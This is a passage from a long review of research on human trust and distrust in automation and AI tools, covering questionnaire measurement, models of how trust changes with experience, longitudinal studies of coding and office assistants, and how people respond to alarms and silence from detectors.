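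The review by Guo and colleagues describes some studies that did find differences between trust and distrust. In a study of shopping websites, Ou and Sia separated basic features, such as working links on the payment page, from extras, such as photography tips on a site that sells cameras. Shoppers' opinions of the basic features mainly affected distrust, and their opinions of the extras mainly affected trust. Distrust also lowered the intention to buy more than trust raised it. In another study, Huang and Dastmalchian found that education was related to trust in society but not to distrust of it. Guo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Komiak and Benbasat, but it is weaker support for two separate scales. Personalised recommendations from an online shopping assistant raised trust and lowered distrust, as a single scale would predict. The review reads the evidence as favouring the two-scale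 model, but Lewicki, who co-wrote it, is not a neutral party because he had proposed that model in 1998.

In Dimoka's 2010 brain-imaging study of buyers, trust activated areas linked to reward and prediction, while distrust activated areas linked to intense emotion and fear of loss. This suggests that the two feel different, but it doesn't show that they are separate judgements, since hope and fear could be reactions to the two ends of one scale.

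### What questionnaires show

Most measurements of trust in AI use a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. It has five statements about distrust and seven about trust, which people rate from 1 to 7. Jian and colleagues found that trust and distrust were almost perfectly opposed, with correlations of −0.95 to −0.96, and concluded that the scale measured one thing. Many researchers have therefore reversed the five distrust ratings and averaged all 12.

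The average can make people with very different attitudes look alike. Suppose a new employee with no view of an AI system gives every statement a 2, and an experienced colleague with strong mixed feelings gives every statement a 6. Their combined scores are 3.7 and 4.3, so both look roughly neutral.

Spain and colleagues later re-examined the scale with users of automation and found that trust and distrust were related but separate factors. A small study of an AI system that estimated property values found the same, but that system never behaved badly, so participants had little reason to distrust it.

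Scharowski and colleagues ran a much larger test and registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Each of their 1,485 participants in the United States watched a video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system worked well and the other failed. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. The good chatbot correctly said that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Participants filled in the Jian scale after each video.

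The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a model with an assumed number of underlying attitudes reproduces the pattern in people's answers. They judged the fit by three common measures. RMSEA and SRMR measure how far the model is from the data, so lower values are better. CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which the answers are unrelated, so a higher value is better.

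| Measure | Target | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or lower | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or higher | 0.887 | 0.952 |

A model that treated trust and distrust as a single factor missed all three fit targets. A model that separated them fitted much better but still missed the RMSEA target by a wide margin, so it does not describe the data well by the study's own standard. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report the trust and distrust scores separately and never combine them.

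The average scores, however, look much like what a single scale would produce. The failing car scored 2.04 points lower on trust than the good one and 2.05 points higher on distrust. For the chatbots, the differences were 2.57 and 2.50. In each of the four videos, the average trust and distrust scores added up to about 7. The videos showed systems with either no faults or glaring ones, so they gave people reasons to change both attitudes at once. A video that gave people a reason to distrust a competent system would have been a better test of whether trust and distrust are separate.

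The evidence for two factors therefore comes mostly from differences between individuals. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70 across all responses, but the published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video. Many of these people must have given answers that don't fit neatly on one scale, either because they had mixed attitudes or because of how they fill in questionnaires.

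### Whether the wording creates the second factor

All the distrust statements on the Jian scale are negative about the system, and all the trust statements are positive. People sometimes misread or skip over negative statements. Some also tend to choose high numbers whatever the statement says, which raises their trust and distrust scores together and makes the two look less like opposites. Either problem could produce a second factor even if trust and distrust were a single attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that negative wording has distorted questionnaires on usability and website appearance, where researchers decided against treating the extra factor as real.

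They reply that there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust, and that no such reasons existed for website design. That may justify keeping two scores, but it weakens the factor analysis as evidence, because a second factor can't confirm the theory if researchers need the theory to tell whether the factor is real or a product of the wording.

Scharowski and colleagues also cite correlations with emotions. Trust correlated with positive feelings at 0.41 and distrust at only −0.17, while distrust correlated with negative feelings at 0.46 and trust at −0.32. They argue that if distrust were simply trust reversed, only the signs should differ. But this evidence has the same problem, because people also answer the emotion questionnaire by choosing numbers. A habit of choosing high ones would strengthen every positive correlation and weaken every negative one, which is the pattern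 they found.

HAITS offers a little evidence on this. Four of its five statements on benevolence and integrity contain the word "not", yet they formed a factor separate from perceived risk, so people overlooking the "not" is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ignoring the sign, perceived risk was also much more closely related to competence trust (0.60) than to affective trust (0.27). Distrust of AI seems to have more to do with doubts about its work than with a lack of warmth towards it.

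But HAITS does not settle whether distrust is a separate attitude. Its risk statements are all unfavourable to the AI, and its other statements are all favourable. It is also not fully independent evidence, because Sun and colleagues took some of its statements from the Jian scale. Four of the five risk statements are Jian's with "AI" in place of "system".

A better questionnaire would measure each attitude with both favourable and unfavourable statements about the AI. For trust, it might pair "I can count on the AI to finish the job" with "I doubt that the AI will finish the job". For distrust, it might pair "I expect the AI to cause harm" with "I feel safe from harm by the AI". If the answers grouped by attitude, that would be good evidence that distrust is separate from trust. If they grouped by whether the statement was favourable, the apparent separation would more likely be due to wording.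 Until someone tests this, it makes sense to report both scores, since anyone can combine them later, but reporting them separately doesn't prove that they measure different attitudes.

People who openly express trust and distrust at the same time seem to be rare. Pessianzadeh and colleagues found both in only 1% of the Reddit posts they studied. Their language model recognised just 15% of such posts in its test set, but human annotators also put only 67 of 2,227 posts (3%) in this category. However, a Reddit post is usually about one experience, so someone who praises a chatbot's code in one post may complain about its invented references in another.

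### Whether distrust is useful

Researchers have mostly treated trust as good and distrust as bad, and Guo and colleagues list many harms of distrust. Employees who distrust their organisation or its managers tend to perform worse, feel less committed and think more about leaving. Distrust can also provoke distrust in return. In a 2002 study by Simons, employees who saw that their managers did not do what they said took this as a sign that the managers distrusted them, and distrusted the managers in return. When employees distrust software, the managers who introduced it can react in the same way. If Farah's team treats every new feature as a trick, the insurer may start to monitor the team more closely.

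Distrust also has benefits. It makes people look for information and consider in advance how an arrangement might go wrong. It can protect a group from groupthink, in which members stop questioning a shared view, and some organisations build distrust into roles such as auditor. But safeguards can also reduce trust. Malhotra and Murnighan found in 2002 that binding contracts produced good cooperation but significantly reduced trust, while non-binding contracts produced less cooperation without the same loss of trust.

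Laboratory studies suggest ways that distrust might improve thinking. Schul and colleagues found that distrust brings to mind ideas that conflict with a message. In their 2008 experiments, distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies were less helpful. Other experiments found that distrust could increase creativity and improve memory. But Ruth Mayo, who reviewed this research, points out that a distrustful mindset also leads people to disbelieve correct information. Distrustful users of an AI system that is right most of the time have many chances to make that mistake.

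Peters and Visser argue that people need distrust to avoid relying on AI when it is wrong, because lower trust only makes them rely less on all its output, right or wrong. Suppose ten of Farah's 100 drafts are wrong. If she trusts the system less and redoes 20 drafts at random, she will on average redo 18 good ones and only two of the ten wrong ones. To do better, she needs reasons to reject particular drafts.

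That is true, but it shows that she needs to tell good drafts from bad ones, which is not the same as distrust. If she distrusted all 100 drafts equally, she would still have to check them all or choose at random. Distrust would help if it led her to look for signs of error and she knew what to look for. Mayo recommends a different attitude, in which people pause before accepting or rejecting a claim and focus on whether it is accurate. This also depends on knowledge. Farah may be able to assess a draft on flood damage, but pausing over a legal question she doesn't understand will not tell her the answer.

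Measuring distrust may still help researchers understand what a design does. Many developers of explainable AI, which gives reasons for its outputs, expect explanations to increase trust, but *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) describes the experimental results as mixed. One possible reason is that a good explanation can expose a fault users would otherwise miss. An explanation that made users confident about sound drafts and wary of unsound ones might leave the average trust score unchanged, and researchers who measured only trust would conclude that it had no effect.

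### Distrust of a system that works

Paaßen and colleagues argue that distrust can be justified even when a system makes no errors. They imagine software that estimates a person's future risk of many illnesses. Independent agencies have certified that it meets every requirement, and a health insurer uses it to raise a customer's premium or refuse cover. The customer would probably distrust it, and Paaßen and colleagues think she might be right to. The insurer would profit from overestimating her risk, even if it doesn't do so. She also can't see how the software estimates her risk, and she may believe that no machine should make such a decision.

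They call this attitude *healthy distrust* and define it as a careful or negative stance, partly rational and partly emotional, towards a particular use of AI in its social setting. This is broader than the active expectation of harm, since it includes a mere feeling that something isn't right. Because the distrust is directed at the use rather than the software, the same customer could reasonably welcome the same score from her doctor. In Lee and See's terms, she objects to the system's purpose, so better accuracy would not answer her objection. Paaßen and colleagues favour the two-scale model and cite Peters and Scharlau (2025) for the view that people can trust and distrust the same system at once. Their insurance example does not depend on that model, though, because a customer with very low trust in this use of the software would have the same reasons to object.

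They also draw on Luhmann's distinction between risk, which people take through their own decisions, and danger, which comes to them from outside. The insurer takes a risk when it decides to use the software, but for the customer, who has no say, the software is a danger. Luhmann thought trust applies only to risk, so on his view it makes no sense to ask her to trust the software. Many employees are in between. Farah can decide whether to accept each draft, but she did not decide that her team would use the system.

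We need a standard for calling distrust "healthy", because a feeling that something is wrong may come from prejudice or rumour. Paaßen and colleagues suggest judging distrust by what it relies on. A doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis relies on her experience with the disease. A computer scientist with no medical training might doubt the same diagnosis because of a flaw in the image. People whom a system treats unfairly because of their race can learn of the problem from its effects, without technical knowledge. This standard is sensible, but people without relevant experience often can't tell whether their own distrust meets it.

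Paaßen and colleagues take seriously the objection that healthy distrust could delay useful systems, and they ask how long an institution should wait for everyone to overcome their distrust. They think the delay is worth it for many current uses, given past cases of discrimination, surveillance and data theft. That answer is less convincing for uses with no such history, where vague unease could delay a system that would help both employees and customers. It would be more reasonable to treat unease as a reason to investigate a system than as a reason to refuse it.

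Even well-founded distrust may change nothing if the person can't act on it. Paaßen and colleagues point out that workplace rules may force people to follow results they distrust. If Farah's employer penalises her for changing too many drafts, she may approve a payment even though she correctly expects it to underpay the customer.

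## How trust rises and falls with experience

Farah came to expect underpayments because she had watched the system misread invoices. A questionnaire at the end of the month would record her opinion by then, but not how it had formed. Researchers have mostly measured trust only once, at the end of an experiment. Two people with the same score may differ in that one's trust is falling after a run of errors while the other's is rising after a run of good work. To see how experience changes trust, researchers have to measure it repeatedly in the same people as they use the same machine.

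### A pump that failed twice

John Lee and Neville Moray measured how trust changed with experience in a 1992 experiment on a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the set-up. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, each by hand or on automatic. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell substantially after each fault.

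Trust also took time to recover. In the first of four experiments in John Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), both temporary and continuing faults affected trust over several trials. Lee and Moray built this delay into a time-series model that calculates trust after each trial from the plant's output, whether a pump failed, and how much the operator trusted the system one trial earlier.

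A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows the effect of carrying trust over from one trial to the next. Suppose an operator's trust is normally 8, a fault lowers it by 3 points, and half of any shortfall carries over to the next trial. After a single fault, trust falls to 5 and then climbs to 6.5, 7.25 and 7.6. If the fault continues, each trial takes off another 3 points on top of the shortfall carried over, so trust falls to 5, 3.5 and 2.75 and eventually settles near 2. Trust therefore takes several trials to recover from a passing fault or to adjust to a lasting one. Lee later added operators' confidence in their own skill to a model of this kind, to explain when they switched to manual control.

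Both faults came after long runs of good performance, so the experiment can't show whether trust fell so far because failures affect trust more than successes do, or because rare failures are surprising. In 2012, Manzey and colleagues found a similarly sharp drop, but their participants also saw only one or two failures, compared with 20 successes.

### What one error costs

Yang and colleagues gave 75 participants an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it made mistakes, but not how many. They first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw one of the pictures next to a new one and chose the one they remembered. The aid then recommended left or right, and they made a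 final choice, learned whether that choice was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

Participants answered before they saw the recommendation, so Yang and colleagues could tell how each person would have done alone. Six combinations occurred often enough to analyse.

| Person's own answer | Aid | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
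| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the person's own answer and the final answer were the same, a wrong recommendation moved trust roughly three times as far as a right one. Surprise can't fully explain this, because the least reliable aid was wrong 12 times in 40, and the size of the changes in trust didn't depend significantly on how reliable the aid was. After the last trial, average trust was 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. The 70% aid apparently ended up lowest because it failed more often, not because each failure lowered trust more.

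The same error reduced trust more when the trial ended badly. Among people whose own answer had been right, a wrong recommendation reduced trust by 3.7 points if they stuck to that answer and by 5.0 if they let the aid change their mind. Yang and colleagues attribute this to *outcome bias*, the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly. They illustrate it with two imaginary patients whom a medical system wrongly classes as being at very low risk of colon cancer. One insists on an examination anyway, and doctors remove the growths in time. The other can't afford one and develops cancer.

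Some of the difference may arise because participants chose whether to follow the aid. They may have followed it when they trusted it most, and so had more trust to lose. But if the outcome does matter, Farah will learn too little from the bad drafts she catches. An underpayment she corrects in ten seconds is as good a sign of a faulty system as one that leads to a complaint, but it will probably do less to change her mind.

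People also seem to compare the aid with themselves. A right recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when the person had been wrong and by 1.2 when they had already been right. An error should also lower trust more when the person could have managed alone, because the aid has failed at something they found easy, but the evidence for this is weaker. When the final answer was wrong, the aid's error lowered trust by 5.0 points if the person had been right alone and by 4.2 if they had not, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.07).

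That comparison also doesn't separate being right alone from being misled by the aid. In the cases with the 5.0-point drop, the aid had led people to give up a correct answer, whereas in the others it had only confirmed a wrong one. The drop was just 3.7 points among people who had been right alone and kept their answer. Perhaps being right alone makes the drop larger only when the aid then misleads people.

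Yang and colleagues call both influences irrational. This seems fair for the outcome, since an error is equally good evidence about the aid whether or not anyone acted on it. It is less fair for the comparison with oneself, because an aid that is right when the person is wrong helps more than one that repeats what they already knew.

Errors also differ in ways that the picture task left out. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) found that people's willingness to rely on AI depends on how serious an error is and when it comes. What people think they are using may also matter. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) found that when forecasts were poor, managers made larger adjustments to those from AI than to those from traditional models, even though both kinds performed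 identically.

### A running tally

The changes in trust measured in the picture task must shrink as people gain experience with a system. If each success kept adding about 1.5 points and each failure kept taking off about 4.3, trust would rise whenever the system was right more than about 74% of the time. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, someone who started at 50 would reach 87 after 40 trials and pass the top of the scale within another 20, which is impossible.

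They do in a model from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. It keeps two running totals for each person, α for good experience with the system and β for bad experience. Predicted trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the good share of the total:

trust = α / (α + β)

α and β define a beta distribution, which gives the probability of each level of trust between 0 and 1, and the predicted trust is its average. Each success adds a fixed amount, w_s, to α, and each failure adds another fixed amount, w_f, to β. The starting values represent a person's attitude before the experience begins. Someone inclined to trust machines starts with a higher α than β, and someone with firm views starts with a large sum of the two, so new experience changes the prediction less.

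Guo and Yang illustrate the model with w_s = 20 and w_f = 50, values they chose for a diagram and did not estimate from data. If a person starts with α = β = 50, trust is 50/100, or 0.50.

- After a success, trust is 70/120, or 0.58.
- After a failure, it is 50/150, or 0.33.

The failure moves trust twice as far as the success.

The model also predicts where trust will settle. Let r be the system's reliability, the proportion of tasks it gets right. After n tasks it has succeeded about r × n times and failed about (1 − r) × n times, so α has grown by r × n × w_s and β by (1 − r) × n × w_f. As n increases, the starting totals become too small to matter and n cancels out, which leaves:

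long-run trust = r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

With the same weights, long-run trust is 18/(18 + 5), or 0.78, for a system that is right 90% of the time, and 19.8/(19.8 + 0.5), or 0.975, for one that is right 99% of the time. If successes and failures had equal weight, long-run trust would equal r. The extra weight on failures keeps trust below r, and the gap is much wider for a fairly good system than for an excellent one.

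These weights probably underestimate trust in the picture task. They imply long-run trust of 48 out of 100 at 70% reliability and 62 at 80%, whereas participants finished at 57 and 74. But participants had seen only 40 recommendations, so their trust may not have settled.

### Why experienced users may notice a decline late

Suppose the person who started at 0.50 now sees 100 successes in a row. Their α is 2,050, their β is still 50, and their trust is 0.976. One failure raises β to 100 and lowers trust to 0.953. The same failure would have lowered a beginner's trust by 0.17, about seven times as much. The person would need another 103 successes to get back to 0.976. In the simplified version of Lee and Moray's model, one good trial would recover half the loss.

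If the system gets worse without warning, this person will be slow to notice. The table shows the formula's predictions for this person if reliability falls to 70% after those 100 successes, and for a new user who starts at that point.

| Tasks since the decline | Experienced user | New user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The new user is close to the long-run value of 0.48 after ten tasks, while the experienced user is still far above it after a hundred. The most experienced staff may therefore be the slowest to notice that a system no longer works, which is a problem if an organisation relies on them to judge it.

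Trust is also slow to recover when a system improves. OpenAI's agents finished 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% in October. If a researcher's trust started at 0.50, it would fall to 0.12 after 100 such tasks at the March rate. After another 100 at the October rate, it would rise only to 0.18, although the formula would eventually bring it to 0.25 at that rate.

These are consequences of the formula, and nobody observed them in the experiment behind it. Guo and Yang assume that the system's ability stays constant. A real user might see three failures in a row and realise that something has changed, which the formula cannot represent.

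### How well the tally fits

Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people in a simulated surveillance mission. Each person steered four drones with a joystick and also checked the drones' pictures for threats, using an automated detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They could see only one of the two displays at a time. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials, and the session took about an hour.

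To predict each person's ratings, Guo and Yang estimated typical values of α, β, w_s and w_f from the other 38 people. They then adjusted these values using the person's own first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The average error (root mean square) was 0.072, or about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for another model, Optimo. For most people, failures had more weight than successes.

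The comparison favours the new model somewhat, because Optimo normally also uses people's behaviour, such as how often they step in. Guo and Yang removed that input so that all three models worked from the system's performance alone. They also did not report how well the simplest guess would do, which is that trust stays at the person's last rating. That guess might do quite well, because most people's ratings settled down during the session. The new model's error rose from 0.059 when people gave a new rating every two trials to 0.085 when they gave one every 25.

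The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang grouped participants by the size of the model's prediction error and by how much trust they reported, and found three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust with the system's performance and then settled, as the model predicts. "Oscillators" reported trust that rose and fell a great deal. "Disbelievers" reported very low trust throughout, however well the detector performed. The model's good fit to the first group is to be expected, because prediction error was one of the sorting criteria. The disbelievers are more informative, because they suggest that good performance alone may not earn some people's trust, at least within an hour.

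More basically, the formula ignores the order of successes and failures. With the weights above, trust ends at 0.77 whether ten failures come before 90 successes or after them. Few people would report the same trust after ten wrong drafts in a row as after 90 right ones. Lee and Moray's model gives recent trials more weight, so it may better predict trust in a system that breaks suddenly, even though it did worse on drones whose reliability never changed.

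Patricia Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), offers mixed support for the tally. It combines laboratory experiments on legal decisions and delivery planning with interviews in a logistics company. People became more tolerant of errors as they got to know an AI system, which fits the shrinking steps. Kahr warns that this tolerance is not always appropriate. But some early experiences anchored people's behaviour, so they relied on the system too much or too little for a time after its performance changed. Trust and reliance also followed different paths, so a formula for one can't simply be used for the other.

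The model also assumes that people learn at once whether the system was right. Participants in the picture task did, but Farah often doesn't. If her system is right 90% of the time and she misses half of its errors, it seems to her to be right 95% of the time. In the formula, her missed errors count as successes, so her trust settles at 0.88 instead of 0.78, and it would settle even higher if she missed more of them.

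### AI tools over days, months and years

Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, as de Jong points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026). Longer studies usually collect a few ratings and don't record every success and failure, so they can't directly test whether trust follows a tally of them. They can still show whether people who use the same tool come to agree about it.

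Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, followed 71 computer science students in San Diego as they learned to use GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code. About half had never used it. In an 80-minute class, an instructor explained how such systems generate text, showed Copilot producing both correct and incorrect code, and gave the students a short exercise. The students then had ten days to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines with Copilot's help. After each stage, they reported how their trust had changed.

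| | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the class | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| During the project | 39% | 24% | 37% |

Students' average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.96 to 3.08 and then to 3.15 on a five-point scale, but neither change was statistically significant. The average changed little because trust rose among many students and fell among many others. Of those whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code. Of those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code, and the same share said that Copilot needed a competent programmer to do part of the work. The students had the same assignment and tool, but they wrote different prompts and presumably met different errors.

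Many students gained trust despite seeing mistakes in class, and about a quarter of those whose trust rose during the class mentioned incorrect code when they explained why. The students did not need the instructor's examples to work, which may be why errors in them damaged trust less than errors in the students' own projects. The class most clearly increased students' agreement that they knew what Copilot would do next, from 2.59 to 3.58. They may have understood Copilot better or only felt that they did. Coding assistants have improved a great deal since the course, which ran in spring 2025, so the level of trust measured then is out of date.

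Employees' attitudes to an AI tool can also change while their average trust stays about the same. Shoghli, Ardecani and Hezaveh (2026), in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, surveyed employees of North Carolina's transport department before and after an eight-week trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. Among the 124 employees analysed, average trust hardly changed, but ratings of the tool's usefulness fell significantly. At the start, Shoghli and colleagues sorted the employees into Skeptics, Cautiously Positive users and Champions, based on trust, usefulness, ease of use and intention to use the tool. By the end, 40% of the Skeptics had become Cautiously Positive, and 68% of the Champions had moved to a less enthusiastic group.

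Some of this movement among pessimists and enthusiasts would have happened without any experience of Copilot. People's answers vary randomly from one survey to the next, so those who give extreme answers the first time tend to give more moderate ones the second time, even if their views haven't changed. Without a comparison group that had no access to Copilot, nobody can say how much of the movement this explains. The answers are also harder to compare because the first survey asked about expectations and the second asked about experience.

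Employees' use of the tool is harder to explain this way. They kept using it for communication and summaries but used it less for charts and presentations, so they seem to have learned which functions were worth using. After the trial, fewer mentioned worries about accuracy and data privacy, and more mentioned worries about jobs and skills.

Attitudes also moved in opposite directions in a smaller study. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over about six months. Ratings of AI's reliability on an eight-point scale went from 4.1 to 5.0 and then 4.9, while ratings of data safety fell from 5.9 to 5.5 and then 4.9. The tally predicts that reliability ratings will rise and then level off, but it can't explain why confidence in data safety fell, because it has only one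 total for good experience and one for bad.

This evidence is thin because the three surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents, who were not all the same people each time. Hümmer and colleagues also set four mathematical problems, and the results suggest why experience with AI can mislead. In the last survey, 48% of answers to the hardest problem were correct, but confidence that the answer was right was about 35 percentage points higher. Only people who had used ChatGPT for a problem rated their confidence, so the gap may partly reflect a difference between them and the other respondents. Still, users who can't tell that an answer is wrong will count it as a success.

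*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2025) covers the longest period of use. It draws on interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. The experts readily pointed out the system's flaws but had come to trust it. To protect their colleagues' well-being, they sometimes overrode decisions they knew were correct. People who lost trust early may have moved to other work before the interviews, so the study may make trust look more durable than it is.

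Inconsistency disrupted the experts' trust, as did the company's frequent attempts to improve the system. The changes made the system harder for them to understand and control. Even a change that raises accuracy can have this effect, because some of what experienced users know about the system's strengths and weaknesses stops being true.

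## What decides whether people follow, ignore or override a system

The logistics experts who overrode correct decisions to protect their colleagues trusted the planning system, and other people follow systems they don't trust. What people do with automation depends on several things besides trust. Researchers noticed early that one of them is how good people think they are at the job themselves.

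### Trust against self-confidence

An operator who only half trusts a pump controller may still use it if she expects to do worse by hand. Lee studied this comparison in the four experiments of his 1992 dissertation, all on the simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators rated both their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand. They tended to choose automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when the reverse was true.

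Lee turned this into a time-series model that predicts how much an operator will use each controller. Its inputs are trust, self-confidence and individual bias, which is a person's steady leaning towards manual or automatic control. Like Lee and Moray's model of trust, it carries values over from one trial to the next. It accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. In the third experiment, it also described what operators did under different faults, and the individual biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. The fourth experiment, on where operators got their information, showed that they checked controllers more often when they didn't trust them.

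Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system, although the system was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Suppose Farah correctly expects 90 of every 100 of the system's drafts to be right, but thinks she would get 95 right by herself when she would actually get 85. She will wrongly choose to rely on herself and get five more wrong in every hundred, even though her trust in the system is accurate.

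The same error can also affect two people differently even if they trust the system equally. Lee and See cite a study of a car navigation aid in which mistakes reduced trust and use more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Those who knew the city could navigate well without the aid.

Choices like these can reinforce themselves. For example, two operators might both rate their own skill at 6 out of 10. One starts with a trust of 6.5 in the controller, switches it on, watches it work and comes to trust it more. The other starts at 5.5 and runs the pump by hand, so she learns little about the controller and has no reason to change her mind. After a few hours, one always uses the controller and the other never does, because their trust differed by one point at the start. Lee and See suggest that this loop may explain why operators differ so much from each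 other, and why trust often fails to recover fully after a machine improves.

The loop should be weaker when people can see a system's work without having to act on it. Farah can read a draft and throw it away, but an operator can only see a pump controller at work by letting it control the pump. An AI agent that pays invoices is more like the pump controller. An accountant who has taken the job back from the agent no longer sees its work, unless somebody lets it prepare payments without sending them.

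### How much trust explains on its own

Trust does not seem to be the main reason people use automation, since on the whole those who trust a system more use it only slightly more. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between people's ratings of trust and how much they used or agreed with a system. The average was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in behaviour. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from only six people. Trust was somewhat better at predicting how often people checked the automation. Those who trusted it more tended to check it less, with an average correlation of −0.31, but that average comes from samples of only 35 and six people.

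This seems to conflict with Lee's model, which explained well over half of the variation. Patton's list even includes three slightly negative correlations from Lee and Moray's own 1992 experiment. Lee's model explained more partly because it included self-confidence, bias and earlier values. Lee also followed the same operators over time, while Patton's correlations compare one person with another.

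An invented example shows how both results can be true:

| | Trust, first day | Use of automatic control | Trust, third day | Use of automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who doubts her own skill | 4 | 70% | 6 | 90% |
| Operator who is sure of his | 7 | 20% | 9 | 40% |

Each operator uses the controller more as their own trust in it grows, but on both days the operator who trusts it more uses it less. A manager who surveyed this team once and ranked people by trust would wrongly expect the most trusting operator to use the controller most, even though trust does affect how much each operator uses it.

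Patton also ran three experiments in which people could choose whether to use an automated aid. In the first, a warehouse management simulation, people used the aid more when they had high trust in it and low confidence in themselves. Making the work harder didn't change how much they used it, but it didn't lower their self-confidence either. In the second, participants had to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the aid differed between the easiest level and the hardest. The third experiment separated how hard the task was from how hard it felt. Use of the aid varied with how hard the task felt and with changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence. So staff who use an AI tool more in a busy month don't necessarily trust it more.

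### Acting on an alarm and accepting silence

Much automation at work only watches for trouble and raises an alarm. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished two ways people respond to such a system. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds. *Reliance* is taking no precautions while the system is silent. Because the rest of the research uses "reliance" much more broadly, *accepting silence* is a clearer name for the second response.

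The two responses depend on different facts about the system. Suppose Farah's insurer runs 10,000 claims, 100 of them fraudulent, through a fraud detector. The detector catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Silence | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, which gives a *positive predictive value* of 15%. Of the 9,415 claims the detector doesn't flag, 9,405 are honest, which gives a *negative predictive value* of 99.9%. Someone who knew only that the detector classifies 95% of all claims correctly might be surprised that five out of six alarms are false. Honest claims are so much more common than dishonest ones that wrongly flagging even a small share of the 9,900 produces many false alarms.

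Whether Farah should investigate an alarm depends on what a check costs and what it saves. She has to check 6.5 flagged claims, on average, to find one fraud (585 ÷ 90). If a check costs £40 and always exposes any fraud in the claim, finding one costs £260. To find a fraud that the detector missed, she would have to check about 940 unflagged claims, which would cost over £37,000. Even if her trust in the detector stays the same, she should check no claims if a typical fraud costs the insurer £200, and only the flagged ones if it costs £2,000.

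The alarms are still useful even though most are false, because an alarm raises the chance that a claim is fraudulent from 1% to 15%. In a department with more fraud, a larger share of the same detector's alarms would be real. If 1,000 of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent, it would raise 900 real alarms and 450 false ones, so two out of three would be real. A vendor can therefore describe the detector's accuracy honestly and still leave staff with a poor idea of how likely an alarm in their office is to be real.

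### False alarms and misses in the laboratory

People don't neatly separate doubt about a system's alarms, which false alarms justify, from doubt about its silence, which misses justify. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge's value left the safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no help. Each of the other groups had a voice alarm that was perfect, missed 32 of the 40 failures, or went off in 32 of the 40 trials in which nothing was wrong. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

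| Aid | Average time to respond to a failure that the alarm announced |
|---|---|
| No aid (comparable trials) | 0.91 seconds |
| Perfect | 0.41 seconds |
| Misses failures | 0.37 seconds |
| Gives false alarms | 1.69 seconds |

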